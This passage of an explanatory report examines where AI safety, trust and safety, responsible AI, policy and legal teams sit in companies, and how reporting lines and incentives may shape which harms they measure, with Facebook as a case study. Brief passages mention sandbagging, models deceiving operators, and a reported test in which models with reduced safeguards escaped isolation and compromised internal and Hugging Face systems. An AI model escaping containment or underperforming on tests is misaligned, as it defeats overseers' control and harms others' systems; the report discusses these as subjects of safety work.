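# Where AI safety teams sit in a company and which risks they track

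## What is AI safety work in a company, and which departments do it?

AI safety work in a company is the effort to find, prevent and limit harm from the AI systems that the company builds or sells. It includes jobs with little in common day to day. For example, an investigator closes the account of someone who used a chatbot to write malicious software, while a researcher at the same company tests whether an unreleased model will deceive its operators. Companies spread this work across several departments, chiefly trust and safety, product, research, policy and legal. Each department has its own reporting line, the chain of managers who set a team's goals, budget and promotions.

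### Kinds of safety work

Safety staff work on a model during training, release and use. Some developers also treat internal deployment, when only their own employees use the model, as a stage with its own risks. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has separate parts for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

Social networks and online shops were enforcing usage rules long before chatbots existed. The department that writes these rules, detects violations and acts on them is usually called trust and safety. The Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA) treats rule-writing and enforcement as the core of the job in *Key Elements of a Trust & Safety Team*. Larger teams add engineers who build review tools, analysts who estimate how common abuse is, and specialists who answer requests from the police.

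Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives this work to a Safeguards team. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the team runs classifiers, which are versions of Claude set up to recognise particular violations during a conversation. When a classifier detects, say, a likely attempt to produce spam, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. Staff also look for patterns across a whole account and may warn the user or close it. The company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). A smaller group, described on Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigates serious cases, tries to work out who is behind them and shares its findings with the people who build the defences. Nearly all of this work happens while the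 models are in use and is based on what users have actually done.

Fine-tuning teams adjust a model after its main training so that it refuses some requests and handles others with care. The adjusted model is sometimes also given standing instructions. At Anthropic, Safeguards staff advise the fine-tuning teams on which traits to build in. The company also worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation, on how Claude should respond to people who talk about self-harm. The aim was for Claude to answer more carefully in cases where a blunter rule would have made it refuse.

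Alignment research aims to make models pursue what their developers and users intend. It produces experiments, training methods and tests for misbehaviour, mostly during training and before release. It also studies sandbagging, when a model does worse on a safety test than it could. At Anthropic, the Alignment Science team does this work. The Frontier Red Team and the Safeguards team, which tests the usage policy, are separate teams.

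In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers check whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. Several developers have published a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first write a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to a severe harm, and then set a threshold they can test for. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it meaningfully helps someone with only a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical threat. Such a model needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

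In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI designated its Astra model as the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and leaves lesser harms to its other safety work.

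Responsible AI teams handle many of those lesser harms. They work on fairness, transparency and the social effects of AI products, and produce internal standards, documentation and reviews, mainly during design and before release. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a central Office of Responsible AI that gives product teams guidance on "Sensitive Uses". A system falls into this category if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A tool that decides who gets priority for healthcare would qualify.

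Job titles are a poor guide to who does AI safety work. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, and found similar activities called "responsible AI", "AI ethics" and "trust and safety". Anthropic's account of its Safeguards team's work against misuse also describes the company's tests for political and demographic bias.

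Security staff protect models, data and computers from intruders, and they now also have to contain the models themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes an internal cybersecurity test in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. Security staff set up access controls and sealed test environments, and write plans for responding to incidents. Their work has to begin during training, because a model can be stolen or get out before it is released.

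Public policy departments produce proposals for governments. The same OpenAI document is one example, and it proposes rules that would require developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control. The timing of this work depends more on the political calendar than on the stages of any one model. TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* lists among the public policy function's tasks both advising colleagues on how to build products and policies and campaigning to shape public and political opinion about the company.

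Legal compliance staff translate laws into internal requirements and show regulators that the company meets them. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of the company's own practices, including those that go beyond the law. Compliance staff also produce risk assessments and incident reports, and their work covers both the training and use of models because the legal duties cover both. Lawyers in trust and safety also answer demands from police and regulators about particular users.

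### Launch gates, advice and vetoes

Much of this work comes together at the launch gate, a check that a model or feature must pass before release. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through pre-release review and more than 450 cases through its Sensitive Uses programme. These totals don't measure how many launches the reviewers changed or prevented. In an ordinary review, an employee answers a few factual questions, and a tool assigns requirements based on the level of risk.

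A safety review before release can change a product without blocking it. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its testers concluded that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam. The company built new detection methods, including an option to disable the tool for suspicious accounts, before releasing it.

A safety check can also take place during training, well before there is a product to review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

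The people who review a model before launch may have the power to stop the launch or may only advise on it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on releases. It reads the test results and can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides, and the board of directors may reverse the decision. OpenAI specifies that company leaders can make decisions without the group's participation, so it cannot "filibuster." Those leaders also appoint the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

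Anthropic has a different arrangement on paper, with a Responsible Scaling Officer whose duty is to approve relevant training and deployment decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 75 percent for having an executive risk officer, and gave Microsoft, Cohere and G42 25 percent each for roles that came close. These scores are based on what companies have written down, so they don't show whether the officer could stop a launch that the chief executive badly wanted.

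That worry also applies to outside overseers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that AI companies set up a board, preferably of independent experts, to oversee how they use their own models internally. It adds that an external board is no guarantee, since much depends on how final its authority is and who can overrule or disband it, and it cites the outcome of decisions by OpenAI's previous board as evidence. A company can also make a commitment that binds it as a whole. In a submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary reporting scheme, Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a frontier risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, though someone inside the company still has to make that finding.

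Most people in responsible AI have had far less power than any of this suggests. "We had no actual responsibility for any product," one interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues. That person's team had engineers, designers and product managers, but had to look for products to work on. Product teams that let them in were often led by someone with a personal interest in fairness. The ethics staff did win changes, mostly by arguing that a problem was a matter of regulation or product quality, and they had more trouble winning support for concerns that fit neither argument. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), an earlier interview study, several practitioners said that colleagues listened to their concerns because they were senior. Both studies rely on what staff say about their own influence, and Ahlawat and colleagues did their interviews between February and July 2023, at business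 software and social media companies. Still, the studies suggest that advice has some influence without amounting to a veto, and that how much it has depends on who gives it and what the listener already has reason to fear.

### Central and dispersed teams

The most complete account by practitioners of where to put a safety team comes from the field of trust and safety. TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* describes two basic structures. In a central structure, a single team under one head writes the rules, enforces them and advises product teams from the first idea onwards. In a dispersed structure, specialists work inside each business unit and report to its head.

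A central team can apply the same rules to every product, and one identifiable person is accountable for the result. That person may also attend senior meetings and speak independently for users. But the team is more distant from its colleagues, who may come to see it as a cost and an obstacle because it recommends caution when they want growth. They may stop inviting it to discussions of new services, where its advice would be easiest to follow.

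Specialists in a dispersed structure are present when designers make their choices. But they report to the person whose product they are supposed to question, and TSPA warns that this can create an incentive to go along with decisions that serve only growth and profit. Dispersed teams are also less consistent. If two of a company's services build separate systems for reporting abuse, and their reviewers never talk to each other, users get confused and the same post may break the rules on one service but be allowed on the other.

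According to TSPA, most large technology companies have chosen the central structure. Some use a mixture, such as Microsoft, which has a central office and responsible AI "champions" inside product groups. A central team must then divide its own work by job (policy, engineering, operations), by product, or by type of abuse, such as spam or child safety. Dividing by type of abuse gives every listed harm an owner, but a harm missing from the list has no owner until somebody adds it.

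### What the reporting line may signal

The head of a central team usually reports to the chief executive, the chief operating officer or the general counsel (the company's top lawyer). According to TSPA, reporting to the chief executive conventionally signals that safety is a major priority. TSPA says that reporting to the chief operating officer can mean the work fits closely with business needs, but may also mean it gives way when it conflicts with revenue. It adds that a team under the general counsel may concentrate on compliance and have little direct influence on new products.

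TSPA's view of the reporting line is a professional judgement. TSPA gives no data for it and hedges most of the argument with words like "can" and "may". The association was also writing about online platforms, where the harm usually comes from what users post. Its list of functions doesn't include alignment research or dangerous-capability evaluation, so its view may not apply to a research department that tests a model before anyone outside the company has used it.

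In *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*, a lecture at Stanford, Stamos (2026) tells students that many executives see trust and safety as a "cost center" and a hindrance to the product, since it disables ads, blocks accounts and slows development. He says a key use of measurement is to justify spending on the team. If he is right, a safety team chooses its metrics partly with its superiors in mind, so a team that reports to a lawyer has reason to choose different metrics from one that reports to a head of product.

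A safety team's place in the company may affect which harms the company measures, or the organisation chart may only reflect what leaders already care about. In the second case, leaders who fear biological weapons will fund researchers to test for them, and leaders who fear lawsuits will put safety under the general counsel. TSPA's wording is consistent with this, because a reporting line can signal a priority without having created it. Ahlawat and colleagues likewise found that ethics staff needed company leaders' support to get products changed. If the organisation chart only reflects leaders' priorities, giving a safety team a new superior while the same leaders stay in charge should change little about what it measures.

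## How can a team's place in a company change what it measures?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leadership structure and incentives affect how AI companies manage risk. A safety team's place in the company may be part of the reason. It could change what the team measures in five likely ways, by affecting the data staff can see, the measure their managers use, their power over a release, their careers and expertise, and the legal risk of writing down a finding. Each would leave different traces, so researchers can look for them separately. The cleanest way to test all five would be to study a team that moved to another department while its product, the law and the company's leaders stayed the same.

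### The interview studies

Much of the evidence comes from interviews with people who work on the ethics of AI products. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Bogdana Rakova and three co-authors interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, finding many through earlier interviewees. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone, and eleven volunteered time for it outside their official jobs.

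For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff. Many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Ahlawat and colleagues excluded people who did only research from their own study and did not seek out legal or policy staff.

Interviews like these are good evidence of what staff tried to do and where they met resistance. They can't show whether a different reporting line would have changed anything, because none of the studies compared the same team under two superiors. Interviewees also can't report harms they never thought to look for, and they may not know why their advice failed. Many of those who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues admitted that they had little insight into how product teams made decisions. People with the most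 sensitive stories may also have refused to talk. Controlled experiments are rare in other research on responsible AI in companies too. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) found only two among 161 studies.

### The data a team can see

A team can measure only what appears in the data it can access. Someone who reviews flagged conversations can count attempted scams, but may never see a user who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day without breaking a rule. If access to data affects what a team measures, a team that gains new data should start measuring harms it used to miss, even if its goals and managers stay the same.

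Ahlawat and colleagues report that one ethics employee had to audit a product by writing scripts that copied its outputs, because the product team gave ethics staff no connection that matched what customers used. Others wanted to check whether a system treated demographic groups equally but had no demographic data, so they used language, region or postcode instead. Knowing what product teams planned to launch helped ethics staff choose the riskiest projects, but they often depended on personal contacts to find out.

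A narrow assignment can keep a team from noticing a risk, just as missing data can. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China, most of whom did or studied red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. One interviewee worked at a large social media platform where an AI system wrote comments under users' posts. That person's team had four members, each with a different list of keywords to watch, and they discussed only the words on their lists. Red teamers often began work after a product was finished and shortly before its release, and few of them drew on research about actual users. Such tests are unlikely to catch harms that take weeks of use to develop.

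The company had set product teams other goals, so they had little incentive to explain their systems to ethics staff. That lack of incentive could be the underlying cause of poor access. The best evidence against the idea that access to data shapes what a team measures would be a team that had the relevant records for years and still didn't count the harm.

### The measure that managers use

Many technology companies set goals using "North Star" metrics, headline numbers such as revenue or monthly users, with smaller targets for each team. Ali and colleagues found that these metrics affected what ethics staff tried to prove. One intern, at a company that depended on engagement (how much people use a product), had to find evidence that leaving its AI products as they were would lose the company more money than adding friction to them. He saw no such evidence while he was there, and the company's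 data systems weren't built to find it. The staff in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* also often had to express their work in clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave), even when these had little to do with the harm.

The choice of measure can matter a lot. Suppose a chatbot company has estimated the size of five harms over the coming year, and everyone there accepts the estimates. An expected fine is the penalty multiplied by its probability, so a 3 percent chance of an $8 billion penalty over emotional dependence counts as $240 million.

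**Invented figures for an imaginary company, with the rank on each measure in brackets**

| Harm | Conversations that break a rule | Deaths in the worst case | Expected fines | Users lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass scams | 2,000,000 (1st) | 50 (4th) | $40 million (3rd) | 400,000 (2nd) |
| Emotional dependence in a small share of users | 1,000 (3rd) | 500 (3rd) | $240 million (1st) | 300,000 gained (5th) |
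| Help with a pathogen | 300 (4th) | 1,000,000 (1st) | $2 million (5th) | 20,000 (3rd) |
| Biased answers | 60,000 (2nd) | 5 (5th) | $90 million (2nd) | 900,000 (1st) |
| A model acting against instructions inside the company | 0 (5th) | 100,000 (2nd) | $4 million (4th) | 5,000 (4th) |

A trust and safety team that counts rule violations would rank scams first, while researchers who look at worst-case deaths would rank the pathogen first. Lawyers who add up expected fines would put emotional dependence first. A product team that watches for lost users would put biased answers first and would have no reason to look at dependence, since dependent users stay. The model that acts against instructions inside the company ranks second by deaths and near the bottom by every other measure, partly because no customer is involved who could break a rule or leave.

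Choices within a single measure can also change the ranking. The column for deaths leaves out probability. If the pathogen disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and the worst case for dependence has a 1 in 4 chance, the expected deaths are 100 for the pathogen and 125 for dependence, so dependence ranks higher.

If this happens in real companies, two teams with the same data but different targets should rank harms differently, and a team's ranking should change when its targets do. Each team's measure would matter much less if leaders read all four columns before allocating money and staff.

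Some harms may go unmeasured no matter which department a team is in, because nobody knows how to measure them. When ethics staff recommended tools for checking fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80 percent or 85, and often there was no clear answer.

### Power over a release

A team with no authority over a product has to persuade the people who have it, and may end up studying the harms that persuade them. One scientist who joined a major launch three months before release summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Ahlawat and colleagues report that the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure.

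Ethics staff had the most success with two arguments, compliance and product quality, and compliance was the stronger. Product teams saw many harms from AI as hypothetical, but they could picture a regulator, a lawsuit and a bad headline. One interviewee said a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any amount of disagreement among executives.

Arguments about product quality worked because they fitted goals that the product team already had. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. Some ethics staff sincerely believed that an ethical product and a good one were much the same thing, so this wasn't always a tactic. Elections and scandals also gave staff more control for a while. Some practitioners in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* tried to get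 the same effect before a scandal happened by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics". The name plays on the minimum viable product, the most basic version that a company is willing to release. The arguments that worked left out several kinds of concern:

- **Harms to small groups of users.** Fixing them did little for a product's main numbers. One engineer wanted to promote better local civic content, and the product team resisted because so little of what people saw would change.
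- **Explaining a system's decisions and giving users more control over it.** This work went short of resources when teams turned to compliance.
- **Fairness that makes the product worse.** If there was no legal risk in the near future either, one product manager saw "virtually no way" to get the work started.

On these terms, a company could easily neglect the emotional dependence in the invented table. Few users suffer from it and it benefits the product, so staff would struggle to make a case for addressing it until a lawsuit looked likely.

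Sociologists call a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice, or between the practice and its results, "decoupling". Ali and colleagues looked for such gaps by asking ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. The sample is tiny, but an interview with a director at a large company is consistent with it. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that fairness problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, but academics had criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

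A company can also follow a policy without changing the result. One ethics team got a fairness metric added to its company's system for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen groups of users. An interviewee said that getting people to act on the metric was a separate challenge.

In this case, power only partly determined what teams measured. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, because a measurement by itself doesn't get in the way of anyone's goals. So a team without a veto can measure a harm thoroughly and still not get it fixed. But some staff limited their projects in advance to what they expected product teams to accept, so their lack of power did affect what they studied.

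If a team's power affects what it measures, a team that gains a veto should start measuring harms even when no law covers them and measuring them doesn't benefit the product. If it keeps measuring the same things, something else determines what it measures. Several groups at a workshop run by Rakova and her co-authors recommended giving people at many levels of a company the power to stop an AI system, but the workshop couldn't test what staff with that power would choose to measure.

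### Careers and expertise

Ali and colleagues call their interviewees "ethics entrepreneurs", meaning people who have little formal authority and rely on allies, diplomacy and persuasion to change how a company works. Much then depends on these individuals, who also bear the risk. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to find a problem just before a launch and have no protection if he reported it. Several interviewees said that colleagues from marginalised backgrounds were more likely to face this kind of pressure.

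Career incentives can have a less obvious influence on what a team measures. Volunteers in the 2019 interviews had trouble fitting their responsible AI work into performance reviews, so even a valuable finding might earn them no credit. Staff in that position have a reason to choose subjects their managers already recognise.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes protected reporting systems in aviation and medicine, which make it safe for an individual to raise a hazard and ensure that the report has consequences for the organisation. Setting up such a system at an AI company could test how much fear discourages reporting. If staff then reported more hazards in an unchanged product, fear had probably been holding them back. If the number of reports stayed the same, missing data or lack of time would be more likely explanations.

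A team's expertise could affect what it measures even where nobody is afraid. According to *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, companies gave qualitative research low priority, partly because engineering teams often lacked the skills for it. People also described responsible AI in the terms of their own profession. Product managers talked about product life cycles, and lawyers about governance guidelines.

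In principle, we can separate the effects of expertise and career incentives by looking at what specialists measure after they change departments. A biologist who moves from research to trust and safety will keep checking whether AI models help with pathogens if expertise matters most, but will soon focus on spam if promotion matters most and the new department promotes people for reducing spam. Neither explanation would look strong if new specialists kept measuring whatever their predecessors had measured.

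Companies reorganise often enough to allow comparisons of what a team measures before and after it changes departments. The intern at the engagement company, for example, had three bosses in three months. But reorganisations also broke up working relationships and cut staff off from what earlier teams had learned, so a team might measure something different after a move for reasons that had little to do with its new department.

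### The legal danger of a written finding

In a lawsuit, the other side can usually demand a company's internal documents. A study showing that the company knew about a harm may become evidence against it. Staff who know this may write less down or never start such a study.

The clearest example comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In October 2025, a judge in Washington ruled on four documents from the city's consumer protection case against the company. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes messages in which Meta researchers passed on advice from the company's lawyers. According to two of the documents, the lawyers advised removing parts of research that showed Meta knew teenage users were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those findings. Another described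 lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. Meta did not dispute the accuracy of the messages.

Judges have disagreed about whether such advice can stay secret. The Washington judge applied an exception to lawyer-client confidentiality for advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause, and did not decide whether Meta had in fact engaged in misconduct by acting on the advice. In California, a federal judge decided that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that had sided with Meta, the D.C. Court of Appeals then declined in July 2026 to overturn the Washington order, finding no "clear and indisputable error".

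These rulings are about who may read the lawyers' advice, but the fact that lawyers gave it at all matters more for what companies measure. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* quotes Meta's reply that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed". That reply doesn't cover research that never began. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that recently unredacted documents show Meta also rebuffed internal efforts to study the effect of social media on teenagers' health.

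Companies can have other reasons for secrecy. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury the company should keep its user research private because a famous leak had shown him that outsiders would misinterpret it. A company could accept this argument against publishing research and still carry out every study its staff proposed.

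AI companies have reason to watch the cases against Meta. Its recent penalties and settlements come to $42 billion, including $17 billion over teenagers' mental health, according to *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026). The largest penalty, $25 billion over privacy, may shrink on appeal. Olson summarizes legal experts' view in Axios that the US law protecting platforms from lawsuits over their users' posts does not cover what a company's own model writes. Olson expects records of internal warnings and testing to influence judges and juries. That could discourage a company from testing, or persuade it to test more and keep proof that it took care.

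The Meta documents provide less evidence about the effect of a team's place in the company, because the people writing the messages were researchers and the lawyers' advice reached them anyway. If a team's place matters, teams that report to the general counsel should write down fewer findings than other teams in the same company that face the same lawsuits. If every team becomes equally cautious once the lawsuits begin, the law is the cause and the department makes little difference.

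## What happened when social media companies put safety under policy, growth or legal staff?

Social media companies had to decide where to put safety staff years before AI companies did. Facebook, now part of Meta, is the best-documented case, because reporters have interviewed many of its employees and lawsuits have brought its internal messages into court. Policy staff could hold back a safety measure, the company used engagement figures to decide which measures to keep after testing, and lawyers influenced what researchers wrote down. Much of the evidence comes from former employees and people suing the company, and Meta disputes a good deal of it.

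### Policy staff and the content rules

A company's public policy staff try to maintain good relations with governments. At Facebook they also influenced what users saw. In 2014 the company promoted Joel Kaplan, its head of US policy and later its highest-ranking Republican, to global vice president for policy. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) reports that he then began to play a larger role in content moderation and in decisions about how to rank posts. Meta later chose him to replace Nick Clegg as head of global policy. Semafor's report on the appointment pointed readers to a Wired article on how Kaplan "came to rule political speech on Facebook" and to command one of Washington's largest lobbies.

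Enforcing content rules and managing relations with politicians can conflict when a rule affects one party's supporters more than the other's. An executive who manages those relations has a reason to avoid enforcement that angers politicians, even when it is accurate.

After Republicans began to complain of anti-conservative bias in 2016, Kaplan's team started checking by hand how misinformation detectors affected users. Facebook attached about 200 traits to each profile, including political leaning, some supplied by the user and others estimated by models. Policy staff used these traits to group users with largely conservative interests and analysed how moderation would affect their posts. If a detector affected conservatives more than liberals, the team stopped its release and demanded a change. Hao's source for this was a former researcher whose work went through the reviews.

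The researcher said that a medical misinformation detector had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, but policy staff wouldn't allow its release until its makers removed the difference in how it affected the two political groups. Facebook's Responsible AI team, which studied the social effects of the company's algorithms, later disagreed with that approach. The team wrote in its guidance that if one side posts more misinformation, as judged by public consensus, a fair detector should flag more of that side's posts.

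The definition of fairness can greatly affect how many false claims a detector catches. Suppose two political groups of equal size post false medical claims, 9,000 a week from the first group and 1,000 from the second. A detector that catches 80 percent of each group's false claims would flag 7,200 posts from the first group and 800 from the second. It would be fair by the Responsible AI team's definition but unfair by the policy team's. The simplest way to satisfy the policy team would be to flag only 800 posts from each group. The detector would then catch 1,600 false claims instead of 8,000, including fewer than one in ten of the first group's. The researcher told Hao that a detector changed in this way would have "literally no impact on the actual problem".

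If the people who label posts as false are biased, a detector trained on their labels can look equally accurate for both groups and still treat one unfairly. A large difference between the groups would therefore be a good reason to recheck the labels. But by the researcher's account, the policy staff wanted the difference itself to disappear.

This is some of the best evidence that where a department sits in a company affects what it measures. Two departments of one company, under the same chief executive, looked at the same kind of model and defined a fair result in opposite ways. But the account of the blocked detector comes from one anonymous source, and many of the incidents in Hao's article happened before the company adopted the Responsible AI team's methods.

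Hao also collects similar cases reported by newspapers. According to the Wall Street Journal, Kaplan's team used the argument about bias in 2018 to shelve a change to Facebook's recommendations that researchers expected to make the platform less divisive. The New York Times reported that policy executives vetoed or weakened several proposals to reduce the spread of hateful and damaging content before the 2020 election. Facebook disputed the Journal's reporting and challenged the Times's description of events. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team told Hao that these were "individual instances" that the newspapers had mischaracterised, and declined to talk on the record about retraining misinformation models.

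Fox News' *Facebook gave companies 'intrusive' access to private messages and personal data* quotes Guy Rosen, the Facebook vice president who oversaw safety and security, on teams still getting used to "having policy and product involved every step of the way". Early involvement can save researchers from spending months on something that leaders will reject, but it can also end a proposal before anyone has properly tested it. *Joel Kaplan's Policy Team Sways Big Facebook Decisions Like Alex Jones Ban* quotes a Facebook researcher's farewell note, which said that well-supported proposals had been "prematurely stifled or severely constrained", often out of fear of how the public and policy stakeholders would respond. If that is right, a list of formal vetoes would understate the policy team's influence, because staff would have abandoned some ideas before any veto.

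Kaplan acted with the approval of Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, according to Fox News. That makes it hard to put all the blame on the reporting line. A chief executive who worried about conservative complaints could have asked another department to do the same checks.

Twitter formed a Trust and Safety Council of dozens of independent organisations in 2016, and Facebook announced its Oversight Board, which rules on particular moderation decisions, in 2020. TSPA describes both as ways to get advice and checks from outside the company. Users can appeal to the Oversight Board about a deleted post, but they can't appeal against an executive's decision to shelve a ranking change, because people outside the company are unlikely to know about it.

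Twitter later laid off many of its safety staff as it became X. Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer (2025) discuss these layoffs and similar ones at Meta on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast about AI and the law. An owner who thinks a safety department is too large can cut it whichever executive it reports to, so Twitter's experience fits the view that the people at the top matter more than the organisation chart.

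### Why the Responsible AI team worked on bias

Facebook's Responsible AI team grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In March 2018 the public learned that the political consultancy had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from Facebook. The chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, then asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start a team to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. Quiñonero had led the group that built Facebook's platform for training AI models, which more than a quarter of the company's engineers were using by mid-2016.

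The new team had five members and could choose its own subjects. One early idea was a model that would find comments expressing extreme opinions and hide them until a user chose to read them. Members also hoped the team would one day review AI projects across the company and stop the ones that broke its guidelines. But their work did nothing for growth, and some of their ideas would have reduced it. Former employees told Hao that the team received few resources and that many of its ideas stayed theoretical.

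In late August 2018, President Trump and other Republicans stepped up their accusations that social media companies were suppressing conservatives. Three weeks later, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since the team was created and asked what he had learned about bias in content moderation. After that meeting, bias was the team's top priority, and Quiñonero had more money and staff.

Bias was a real problem at Facebook, which was running thousands of models and had measured almost none of them for it. A few months later the US housing department accused the company of illegally discriminating by inferring traits such as race and using them to decide who saw housing adverts. Schroepfer also expected Congress to pass laws on bias. The team developed a tool called Fairness Flow, which product teams could choose whether to use. It compares how accurate a model is for different groups,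 for example how well a speech recogniser understands people with different accents.

Facebook had no dedicated team for misinformation and polarisation. Hao asked for a full list of what the company called integrity projects, which dealt with misinformation, hate speech and polarisation. She found that no team, including Responsible AI, was assigned to change the recommendation systems in ways that might limit misinformation. Quiñonero told her that this was other teams' job, and a spokesperson said that Facebook spread the work among teams with expertise in their own parts of the platform. Yet Schroepfer had earlier told Hao that the company's practice was to create dedicated teams for problems that were important and poorly defined.

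In Hao's view, the team worked on bias rather than polarisation because work on bias helped the company avoid regulation and conservative anger, both of which threatened growth. Facebook rejects this. A spokesperson told Hao that the company had created the team because that was "the right thing to do", but this does not explain why the team chose bias over polarisation.

Hao's account counts against the view that a team's position decides what it measures. The team had the same leader before and after the meeting, and Hao mentions no move to another department. The team's work changed when the chief executive's interest did. Ease of measurement may also have contributed. An engineer who knows which group each user belongs to can compare a model's accuracy across groups in an afternoon, while finding out whether a feed makes people more extreme requires following them over time. Researchers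 were also paying more attention to algorithmic bias in those years, and Quiñonero was reading their work.

### How growth targets affected safety work

Facebook tested safety changes the same way it tested everything else. An engineer would train a new model, perhaps to rank posts or catch content that broke the rules, and try it on a small share of users. The company then measured the effect on likes, comments and shares. Krishna Gade, an engineering manager for the news feed from 2016 to 2018, described the process to Hao, who writes that the company discarded models that reduced engagement too much. The company also favoured a measure called L6/7, the share of users who had logged in on six of the previous seven days.

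A test like this can show the drawbacks of a safety measure but not its benefits. Suppose a change to the feed cuts comments by 1 percent and also leaves some users less hostile to their neighbours after a year. The company will see the drop in comments within days, but it won't see the fall in hostility unless someone chooses to measure it and waits for the result.

Facebook's staff measured some of these harms. According to a 2016 internal presentation, the company's own recommendation tools accounted for 64 percent of the times users joined an extremist group. The next year Chris Cox, the chief product officer, set up a task force on polarisation. It found that maximising engagement was associated with polarisation, and that reducing polarisation would reduce engagement. Its members suggested changes such as recommending a wider range of groups, and admitted that some of their ideas were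 "antigrowth". Facebook did not adopt most of the proposals, and the task force disbanded. The product department could identify a harm that its own targets encouraged, but like the ethics staff in the interview studies, it had more freedom to measure problems than to fix them.

Pay and promotion could then discourage staff from trying again. A former Facebook AI researcher told Hao his team had found that users who posted or read melancholy content could end up reading more and more of it. The team proposed that, for these users, the ranking models stop maximising engagement alone. He said leaders hesitated, but a Facebook spokesperson said she could find no record of the proposal. Performance reviews and salaries depended on completing projects, so employees learned to drop those that met resistance.

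Leaders were keener on a model to spot people who might kill themselves during a live video. The model required no change to ranking and had almost no effect on engagement. The same researcher called it "more of a PR stunt" because he doubted that anyone could predict suicide from a few seconds of video. Facebook disputes this and says the team has since identified people at risk and increased the number of welfare checks. But the company hasn't published how accurate the predictions are or how many of the checks were for real emergencies.

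Growth targets could have these effects wherever a safety team sat, because they governed product tests and pay across much of the company. They can also take staff away from safety directly. Stamos tells his students that Meta moved 700 staff to work on growing Reels, its short-video product, while refusing to hire people for child protection. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader, similarly testified in court in August 2026 that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of measures to protect children (Ruwitch, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026).

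### Counting violations and asking users

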